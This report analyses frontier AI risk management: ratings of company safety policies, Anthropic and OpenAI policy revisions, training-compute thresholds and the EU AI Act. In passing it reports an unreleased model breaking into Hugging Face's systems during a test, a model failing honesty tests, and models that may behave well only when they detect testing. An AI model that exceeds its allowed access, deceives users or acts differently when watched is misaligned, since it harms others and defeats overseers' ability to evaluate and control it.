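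The standards also have gaps. The general ones don't explicitly require channels for reporting serious incidents, though some companies have them. They rarely call for outside experts to test a product, although several companies invite such tests. They are also abstract and were not written with frontier AI in mind. Ziosi and colleagues recommend combining the rigour of the standards with the specific tests and triggers in company policies.

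Some problems would remain even after such a merger. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) examines each stage of risk management and sorts the difficulties into three kinds: scientists disagree on the facts, frontier practice conflicts with established methods, or companies do not do what everyone agrees they should.

At the first stage, developers following a standard must state their product's intended use, which is easy for an insulin pump and very hard for a model that writes code, gives medical advice and controls other software. They also have to consider foreseeable misuse, but methods for anticipating it are immature, and most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically.

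ISO 31000 defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives, while the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51 defines it by the probability and severity of harm to people. A firm that took the ISO 31000 definition literally could make the same mistake as the managers in the earlier worked example, who ranked catastrophe by what the firm could lose. *Open Problems* gives priority to Guide 51 for this kind of work and excludes responses that only transfer or accept a risk, because they do not reduce harm.

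### The ratings and the argument over them

Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the nonprofit SaferAI, scored the twelve published policies against 65 weighted criteria from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons. Anthropic scored highest at 34 percent and Cohere lowest at 8 percent, with a median of 18 percent.

They also calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54 percent overall, three times the median.

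| Part of risk management | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The gap in governance is the hardest to excuse, because a company does not need new science to appoint a risk officer or an internal auditor. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining a risk tolerance, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a way to measure them. Most scored near zero on plans to look for unidentified risks.

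Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written down, so a careless company with a long document could outscore a careful one with a short document. They checked whether commitments were present but did not judge their quality. Anthropic's 34 percent also predates its rewrite of February 2026. SaferAI staff helped design the model policy behind the criteria, so someone who doubts that nuclear practice suits AI will not worry about a low score. The Oxford comparison only partly confirms the results, because SaferAI staff co-wrote it too.

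Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who worked on the ratings, argues that companies with separate policies have reinvented risk management badly. The results on governance support him. Other industries learned long ago that the person who wants to launch a product should not be the only judge of its safety, but most AI companies have not written this into their policies.

Defenders of separate policies reply that the standards were no substitute because they were written for narrow AI systems, before general-purpose models arrived, and because standards bodies work slowly. ISO reviews its standards every five years, and its sister body, the IEC, can go up to twelve years between reviews. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, a pace a committee could hardly have matched, and one of them revised a biological weapons threshold to track the threat better.

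The reply explains why companies had to write the thresholds themselves, but not why auditors and tolerances are missing. A developer could follow ISO's structure and still update its tests every month, much as the Berkeley profile added frontier detail to NIST's four functions. So the poor ratings are evidence against policies that ignore general methods, but only weak evidence against special rules for frontier models.

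The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about loss of control, objects that the policies imply unjustified confidence. An if-then rule makes sense only if the test detects the danger in time and the safeguard works, and neither is assured for loss of control. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies offer research directions for this risk instead of working safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research with confidence, and that the judgment was more subjective than the company would like.

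The objection is weaker for biological misuse, because outsiders can attack a filter, count how often they get through, and try again after a repair. But a model that detects that it is being tested may behave well only for that reason, and a more precise risk tolerance would not solve that problem. If the institute is right, companies should stop well before some thresholds, which would be hard for one company to do alone.

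### Whether the policies bind

Anthropic has disclosed several of its own lapses and changes. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushing made the tests worse. In May 2025 it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats covered by one of its security standards. Both changes made the policy easier to satisfy without altering its central promise.

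Anthropic changed its commitment when it rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under the first version, the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still presented the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without measures that keep risks acceptable. The third version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

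Anthropic cites a collective action problem. If one careful developer pauses and the others do not, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research at the frontier. This is a serious argument, but Anthropic also wrote that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it loosened the promise before the pressure meant to justify this had fully appeared. And if every developer measures its risk against its rivals, each can truthfully say that it adds little while the total risk grows.

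Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that competition for recruits can also encourage better safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then usually take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". The mechanism is plausible where talent is scarce, but the evidence comes from the head of a company that benefits from this account. He also proposes legislation in the essay, which suggests that he does not expect competition for recruits to be enough.

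Events in November 2026 tested the new version. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly helped to double the rate of AI progress. These gains multiply, so doubling the rate of progress squares a year's gain. If a normal year brings three times the computing power and makes algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9. At double the rate, one year would bring two years' progress, or 9 × 9 = 81. The company has to estimate the normal rate because nobody can observe how fast progress would have been without AI.

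METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. Readers could not check much of this because Anthropic, to avoid helping other developers, had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

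Five days later, Anthropic said in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress (Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold requires the company to take measures such as ambitious security projects, close monitoring of its own AI development and an outside review of its Risk Report. Anthropic must also hold back until it can make a strong case that the risk is contained if it has clear evidence that no rival will soon build a comparable model, but not if rivals are close behind.

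Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway, so that safety and security measures could keep up. This commercially costly step shows that a company can do more than its policy demands, but it is weaker evidence that the policy constrains the company. A pause in general release also does not determine how the company uses its models internally, and the danger this threshold addresses arises largely inside the laboratory.

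OpenAI changed its training practices in response to both a capability threshold and an accident. In August 2026 the company had early evidence that its Astra model might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI paused about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It also made new monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20 percent more computing, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. The model that broke into Hugging Face had no such monitoring because OpenAI had underestimated it. Safeguards tied to a threshold therefore depend on the developer judging the model correctly.

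At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fitted its systems. Even if that is true, a company that revises its rules as a model approaches the highest threshold has a conflict of interest. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early critique of the 2025 version, had already faulted it for not specifying how sure OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI says the team remains.

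Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* that in September the company cancelled the October launch of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty. Supporters of dedicated rules had predicted delays like this one, which came at a company with strong commercial reasons to launch. But honesty is not one of the framework's three Tracked Categories, so it is unclear whether a written threshold led to the decision. OpenAI might have withheld the model even without a policy on catastrophic risk, because a model that deceives its users is also a bad product.

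OpenAI and Anthropic now keep their legal duties separate from their voluntary safety policies. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to show how its practices match new laws in California and the EU, and Anthropic handles legal requirements outside its scaling policy. Each company can therefore promise more in its voluntary policy than the law requires, and later withdraw those extra promises without breaking the law.

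## Deciding which models count: the training-compute threshold

Most dedicated frontier rules use training compute to define which models they cover. Legislators have to write the definition in advance, in terms that any developer can apply to its own work, whereas a company that writes its own safety policy knows which models it has in mind.

### Working out the total

A dense model uses all its parameters on every piece of text. For these models, a simple approximation gives the total:

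training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers a developer adjusts during training, and tokens are the chunks of text, often parts of words, that the model learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four.

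Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, gives the same figure. The model's training compute is almost four times the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25, but only 38 percent of the usual American threshold of 10^26. Meta would have had to train a model of this size on about 41 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

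For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, the formula should count only the parameters used. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion on any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its training compute was about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold. A regulator who entered all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25 and wrongly place the model above the threshold.

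### Where the two numbers came from

The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy in October 2023 with President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which required developers to report training runs above it. The order set a lower threshold, 10^23, for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. It also covered computing clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). At that speed, a cluster would take about twelve days to perform 10^26 operations.

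President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so its main threshold lapsed before anyone had released a model known to exceed it. The first model that Epoch AI estimates to have passed 10^26, xAI's Grok-3, came out a month later (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). Laws in California and New York now use the same number, as did SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, according to Rijo's *Explaining frontier model* (2026). South Korea also has a compute threshold.

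The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. EU negotiators agreed on this threshold in December 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the leading model. GPT-4 was also the first model to exceed it, at an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate models below it as posing systemic risk.

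Neither number was based on evidence about danger. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) find no evidence in machine-learning research that models trained with more than 10^26 operations are especially likely to cause a catastrophe. Most supporters of SB 1047 defended the 10^26 figure as a rough way to cover the generation of models after GPT-4.

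The tenfold gap between the thresholds is also smaller than it looks. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, and at that rate it grows tenfold in about 17 months. In the 23 months between GPT-4 and Grok-3, the largest estimated training compute rose 22-fold, which matches fivefold annual growth almost exactly.

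### How many models are above each line

Epoch AI's list has 33 models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that Epoch thinks are below that threshold but cannot rule out. The list ends around the middle of 2025. Developers announced about two models above the threshold each month during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, so the number today is probably much higher.

Epoch AI's estimates put at least three models above the 10^26 threshold. It estimates Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10^26 and its successor, Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26, which it describes as the largest known training run. It puts Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1.5 × 10^26, but calls that figure speculative and gives a range that extends below the threshold. Several other leading models have no numerical estimate.

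Larger totals are usually forecasts. In May 2025 Epoch AI projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Its range for 2027 was about 10 to 80, depending mostly on investment and on how many developers could keep up with the leaders. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from GovAI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU line by the end of 2028.

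### Why legislators chose compute

California's frontier law, in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, lists criteria for defining the models it covers. The test should be simple, developers should if possible be able to tell before training whether the law will cover them, and outsiders should be able to verify the answer.

Compute does well on the first two, since a developer has to reserve chips before a large training run and measuring compute requires no judgment about what the model might do. A training run above 10^25 operations costs tens of millions of dollars, so a university laboratory is unlikely to start one by accident. More compute has generally produced more capable models, and the relationship is close enough that Epoch can estimate a model's training compute from its capabilities when the company doesn't disclose it.

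Training compute is harder for outsiders to verify. Ansari finds that the EU, the United States and the UK all relied on the companies' own figures and had no independent way to check them, although advocates of compute rules point out that large training runs need buildings full of chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. When Epoch AI tested its method of estimating compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10^25, above the EU line, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, below it. Throughout its database, Epoch AI treats records marked "likely" as accurate within a factor of ten, so a model with that label recorded at 3 × 10^25 could be below the EU line or above the American one.

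A regulator with legal powers could check training compute better than Epoch can, because it could demand cloud companies' billing records, which already show which chips a customer used and for how long. These records would expose most false reports from developers who rent chips, but they would not cover a company's own data centres, and a developer could split a training run between several providers.

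### Dangerous models below the line

Suppose the compute needed to reach a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. Developers could then match a model that took 10^26 operations to train in 2023 with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations in 2026, less than half the EU threshold. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more models of a given ability, even if nobody is trying to avoid it.

The 10^25 threshold is meant to identify the frontier, but it missed up to half of one expert group's examples of frontier models. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) names eight such models as of March 2025, and only four are on Epoch's list of models above 10^25. The other four are DeepSeek's R1 (built from V3), Alibaba's QwQ-32B, Meta's Llama 3.3 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Turbo S. A leading model is not necessarily dangerous, and one or two of these four may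 be among Epoch's uncertain cases.

Distillation is a more direct way for developers to stay under the threshold. A small model trained on the output of a large one picks up some of the large one's abilities with much less compute. Take a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 10 trillion tokens, one trillion of them written by Llama 3.1 405B. Training the small model takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations, and generating the text takes about 8 × 10^23, at two operations per parameter for each token. The total is half the EU threshold. If the developer also has to count the compute used to train Llama, the total rises to 4.3 × 10^25, more than four times the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan list the treatment of such synthetic data among the questions that any compute rule has to settle in advance.

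Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, takes even less compute. Training Llama 3.1 405B on another billion tokens takes about 2.4 × 10^21 operations, less than 0.01% of the original run. A malicious user could use a run of this size to weaken a model's safeguards, and a law that counts only the new compute would miss the altered model. According to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), California's law adds the compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning to the original total. This closes the gap, but it also covers harmless changes to a large model.

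The most discussed failure of the training-compute threshold since 2024 is that it leaves out the compute a model uses when it runs. Shortly after the veto of SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, which performs better on many tasks when it has more time to reason. A much smaller version, o1-mini, could outperform many frontier models in coding and mathematics. Ball and Ramakrishnan consider it almost certain that SB 1047 would not have covered o1-mini. Users can also run dozens or hundreds of small models in parallel, each working on part of a task, and the compute used to train them does not measure what they can do together.

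*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which extra computing at the time of use lets a model trained with 10^24 operations match one trained with 10^26. The actual reduction in training compute will vary by task. Using the extra computing for repeated attempts helps most where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics or finding software flaws, and less in laboratory work, where each attempt takes days. This gap in a training-compute threshold is therefore probably more serious for cyberattacks than for biological weapons.

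For biology, specialised models are the bigger concern. Such a model could help a skilled team design a pathogen even if it lacked general language ability. Epoch looked for biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) excludes specialised models from its definition of frontier AI but suggests separate thresholds for particular kinds of danger. Executive Order 14110 had already set a lower threshold of 10^23 for biological data, and later frontier laws that copied only the order's higher threshold lost that protection.

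### Harmless models above the line

The same fixed threshold also covers more models than intended. According to Epoch, AI chip performance per dollar has grown about 49 percent a year since 2023. If that continues, a training run that costs $100 million today will cost about $20 million in four years, and companies far behind the frontier will be able to afford it. GPT-4 is still above the EU threshold, although the best models of 2026 are far more capable.

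Epoch's list also includes the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. They can help people commit fraud, which is a present harm, but they are of little use to someone making a virus. A rule based only on compute would treat them like the most capable language models.

More compute doesn't guarantee more ability, even among language models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but testers did not find it much better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked the other companies' improvements in training methods.

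Covering too many models weakens safety oversight as well as adding paperwork. If the few officials who can judge a safety case have to process two hundred of them, they will have less time for the five that matter. Covering too many models also harms competition. In November 2026 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10^25 FLOPs, arguing that large laboratories could absorb the expense of complying more easily than small ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*. The article puts leading models at about 10^27, twice Epoch's figure for the largest known training run, and companies disclose too little to show which is right. Sacks's point holds on either figure, because the proposed threshold would be at least fifty times below the leading models.

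### Other ways to draw the boundary

The alternatives do better on some of California's criteria and worse on others:

| Trigger | Can a developer know before training? | Can outsiders check? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Usually | Roughly | Misses efficient and specialised models |
| Revenue | Yes | Yes, if the accounts are public | Misses rich start-ups with few customers |
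| Designation by a regulator | No | Yes, once the decision is public | Depends on the regulator's skill and speed |
| Capability tests | No | Only with access to the model | Discourages developers from looking for danger |
| Spending on AI research | Yes | Partly, through accounts | Misses dangerous models that cost little |

Legislators mostly use revenue as a second condition. In 2025 a California State Assembly committee added a $100 million revenue test to a compute test to spare small start-ups, and the final law reserves some duties for developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Adding a condition can only shorten the list of covered companies, so it reduces the burden on harmless developers but cannot bring in a dangerous model that the compute test missed. To bring in such a model, a law must cover developers that meet any one of several conditions, which will also bring in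 more harmless developers.

Designation lets officials correct the threshold's mistakes by adding a small model that turns out to be dangerous or exempting a large one that isn't. Brundage and colleagues suggest that technically knowledgeable regulators could grant such exemptions quickly. But someone has to notice the small model before officials can add it, and by then its developer may have published the weights.

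Capability tests measure dangerous abilities directly, which is why companies use them in their own safety policies. But if a law applies only to models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, a developer can avoid the law by not testing for it. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard this incentive as especially harmful because the public still depends on developers for most of what it knows about these risks. The incentive is weaker if a different rule has already made the developer run the tests. Dangerous abilities may also appear during training, when they are hardest to measure.

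Ball and Ramakrishnan would regulate the developer instead of the model. Their sample wording would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced general-purpose AI research in the previous year, or that plans to spend as much in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American companies work at the frontier. A covered company's duties would extend to everything it does with AI, including models too small to count under a compute rule.

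Ball and Ramakrishnan think AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A drug changes little after it leaves the factory, so it makes sense to approve each product. A bank can make a sound financial product dangerous overnight through a failure in its procedures, so American regulators supervise the institution. Similarly, an AI developer might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, or fail to notice an employee who is sabotaging its safety systems. No test of a single model would reveal either problem. Two models can also be dangerous together. A highly capable agent may know nothing about making biological weapons, while a weaker model at the same company has the knowledge but cannot act on it.

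A spending threshold would probably need fewer revisions than a compute threshold, since the list of companies at the frontier changes more slowly than their models do. It also avoids disputes over how to count synthetic data or failed training runs. Companies could still dispute which spending counts, though. The sample wording covers research aimed at a wide range of intellectual tasks and at reasoning comparable to a person's, and a company spending close to $1 billion would have good reason to classify some of that spending as something else.

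More importantly, spending is a poor guide to who ends up with a dangerous model. A small company could distil one, a criminal group could fine-tune a published one, and a specialist biology firm could build one for a few million dollars. A lower threshold would catch some of them. A Michigan bill would cover companies that spent at least $100 million in a year and $5 million on any single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that their proposal, which excludes narrow systems, should not be the only form of AI regulation.

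Bommasani and colleagues, whom California's governor had asked for advice after he vetoed SB 1047, advised against relying on compute alone. They call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and mention the number of users as another possible measure. They recommend deciding what a rule is for before choosing its trigger. A duty to report accidents might sensibly depend on how many people use a model, while a duty to test for weapons knowledge has to apply before anyone uses it. They also want lawmakers to be able to change the measure as well as the cutoff. This is good advice, but it assumes a legislature or agency will keep up with the technology.

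### What a weak boundary costs

How much these errors matter depends on what the rule requires of developers. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. A reporting duty that costs a developer $1 million is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than one in a million. A licensing process that costs $100 million has to lower it by more than one in 10,000. Few harmless models pose enough risk to justify licensing on those terms, so an imprecise threshold does much more damage when it triggers expensive duties.

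This favours a two-step arrangement. A fairly low compute or spending threshold would determine who has to run tests and report the results, and the results would determine who needs costly safeguards. Ansari likewise sees compute as a useful first screen that cannot be the whole regime. The arrangement answers much of Sacks's complaint, because a small developer with a harmless model would pay only for the first step. It also reduces the incentive not to test. However, no one would have to examine models below the threshold.

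Supporters of dedicated frontier rules predicted that a threshold would keep separating the few dangerous models from the rest as training methods changed. On the evidence so far, compute thresholds have not done this well. The number of models above them is on course to reach the hundreds, while some leading models have fallen below them. Supporters can still defend a frontier regime that defines its scope by developer or revises its threshold often, but they can no longer argue that one number in a statute is enough.

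General frameworks don't need a compute threshold, but any framework with binding duties has to decide which uses are risky, and that boundary is no easier to draw. NIST's framework avoids this problem only because it is voluntary. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans, insurance and other services. It defined a decision so broadly that a small business might have needed an assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the ad. A list of sensitive uses would also miss the novice with a chatbot and any model that learns to deceive its developer during training.

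A mistake in a broad framework's list of risky uses can affect millions of ordinary businesses, while a mistake in a frontier threshold affects perhaps a few dozen developers, most of whom can afford lawyers. But a broad framework may still cover a model that its drafters did not foresee, such as a small biology model whose developer would have no obligations under a rule based only on compute.

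## A frontier layer inside a general law: the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, combines broad rules and frontier rules in a single law. It regulates most AI according to how people use it and adds separate duties for the most capable general-purpose models. Both parts are binding and carry fines, so the Act is a more serious test of this nested approach than any voluntary document could be.

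### Two layers

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes the first layer, which sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases. Eight of the bans have applied since February 2025. The second level covers high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, marks exams, scores borrowers or assists in surgery. Their makers must address bias, inaccuracy, vulnerability to attack and lack of transparency, and some organisations that use them must first assess the effects on people's fundamental rights. Chatbots and deepfakes only need labels, and the Act sets no special duties for most other AI.

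None of these categories covers the novice with a chatbot, so the second layer regulates the model itself. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If the model poses systemic risk, the provider must also evaluate it, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model against cyberattack, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026).

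The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, with large effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Unlike American frontier laws, it sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Much of the later argument about discrimination arises because the definition includes effects on fundamental rights but is limited to risks specific to the most advanced models.

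### From the threshold to a fine

Suppose a developer plans to train a language model with 3 × 10^25 operations, three times the Act's threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed the threshold.

When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk despite its size. The maker of a large video generator might have a good case. The developer has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply if the Commission is not persuaded. According to the Commission's guidance on AI agents, a smaller model's autonomy or use of tools can determine whether the Commission designates it as posing systemic risk.

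The developer must then choose how to show that it complies. Most large developers use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission over nine months and published in July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). The Code is voluntary, but Meta must still show by other means that it meets its duties under the Act. Signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but signing does not create a legal presumption that they comply.

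The safety and security chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires a document much like a frontier safety policy. The developer defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards each tier needs, and estimates when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached. It must also state and justify its criteria for accepting a risk, which most voluntary policies did badly. The developer still chooses those criteria, as it would under NIST's framework, but it has to defend them to a regulator. It must confirm the document within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release.

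Before release, the developer also carries out a full assessment. The developer identifies the model's systemic risks, analyses each one and decides whether the level of risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The developer runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it can set by date, training compute or stage of development.

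A signatory cannot leave biological misuse out of its risk assessment at the start, as it could under NIST's framework, because the Code itself names the risk. The signatory could still test badly or accept too much risk.

Before putting the model on the market, the developer then sends a report on its risks and safeguards to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces this layer. After release, the developer has short deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which the law firm BCLP gives as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

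If the AI Office has doubts, it normally begins with a conversation. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical compliance dialogues its "first tool of choice". Since 2 August 2026 it has also had formal powers, which Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out by article:

- Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and information.

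- Article 92 lets it evaluate a model and require access. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that it can use this power when the information it has is insufficient, or when a panel of independent scientists raises an alert. Access can extend to source code.

- Under Article 93 it can order a provider to reduce a risk, restrict the model in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. It usually holds a structured dialogue first, in which the provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

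- Article 101 allows fines, including for misleading answers and for refusing access to a model.

The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that comes to €600 million. The flat amount applies below a turnover of €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €50 million could in principle owe 30 percent of it. For the largest developers, losing access to the European market would probably hurt more than the fine.

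The general law has not diluted the focus on catastrophic risk here. The second layer sets out who must act, when, and what happens if they refuse, and the Code adds the specific dangers to test for. The dispute over the Code was about dangers omitted from that list.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) contained two commitments for all providers and another sixteen for those whose models pose systemic risk. It also divided risks into two lists. Providers had to assess every risk on the first list but could choose whether to consider those on the second, which included discrimination and other risks to fundamental rights.

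Civil society groups objected within days. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), by the digital rights group Center for Democracy and Technology, pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk expressly includes fundamental rights. A recital, one of the explanatory passages before the Act's articles, also gives harmful bias, discrimination and loss of privacy as examples. Members of the European Parliament who had worked on the Act complained that it was undemocratic for unelected experts to make optional the risks that elected lawmakers had put into a binding law.

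The argument for the drafters' choice is that such harms depend on how a model is used. Whether a language model discriminates against job applicants depends on the employer's instructions, the records the model reads and how the employer uses its ranking. The model's developer may never see any of these. The Act's first layer already covers hiring software, and the company that makes the software can test it in its actual setting.

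That argument doesn't separate the two lists cleanly. Manipulation and cyberattacks also depend on what users do with a model, and both were on the compulsory list. Bias can also begin in training. If fifty small companies build hiring tools on one model, each would have to discover the same fault, and none could retrain the model.

The drafters have a better defence in the other half of the definition. The Code's chairs write in their published statement that systemic risk is, at its core, specific to capabilities at or beyond the frontier. Small, old models can discriminate too, so much discrimination would fail that test, whereas real help with a new pathogen might pass. But this reading gives the recital's examples little effect, and the critics could fairly ask why lawmakers included them.

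The final text, published on 10 July 2025, requires providers to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It also restores some of what the third draft had removed. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers are also expected to identify other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) by ALLAI, a Dutch nonprofit, explains that providers first list possible risks from broad types that include public health, safety, fundamental rights and harm to society, then identify which of them are systemic risks of their model.

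So a provider has to look for risks to rights, but it can leave a risk such as discrimination by its model out of the full analysis if it concludes that the risk is not specific to frontier capabilities. It cannot exclude the risk of biological weapons in this way. In cases of doubt, the Code tells providers to interpret the types of risk by the probability and severity of harm and by the Act's definition, which brings back the original disagreement.

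When enforcement began, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed "threats to fundamental rights" alongside the four compulsory risks as risks that providers must address. A provider would find it hard to ignore fundamental rights completely after that, though the statement doesn't specify what an adequate assessment would contain.

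This is crowding out in a limited sense. In one document, the drafters required detailed treatment of four mostly catastrophic risks but imposed a weaker duty for risks to rights than critics believed the law required. A developer with one evaluation team will naturally work first on the tests it cannot avoid.

But there is no good evidence that the drafters weakened the duty on discrimination to make room for one on biological weapons. Their legal reading of "systemic" would have excluded much discrimination even if nobody had been worried about pandemics. Providers also had reason to resist tests for discrimination, because these are expensive and could produce evidence for lawsuits. And the drafters kept it compulsory to assess harmful manipulation, which already affects people.

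The strongest defence of the final text is that the Act's other layer protects people from discrimination, but that layer's delay makes the defence less persuasive.

### Two timetables

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the Act, postponing most duties on high-risk AI systems a few days before they were due to begin. The law firm Steptoe confirms that it did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

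| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| First eight bans | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
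| Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

A job applicant therefore waits another sixteen months for the Act's protection against a biased hiring tool, while the Commission can already investigate the company whose model the tool uses. Data protection and equality laws still apply in the meantime, but they mostly help after something has gone wrong, and the applicant may never learn that software rejected the application.

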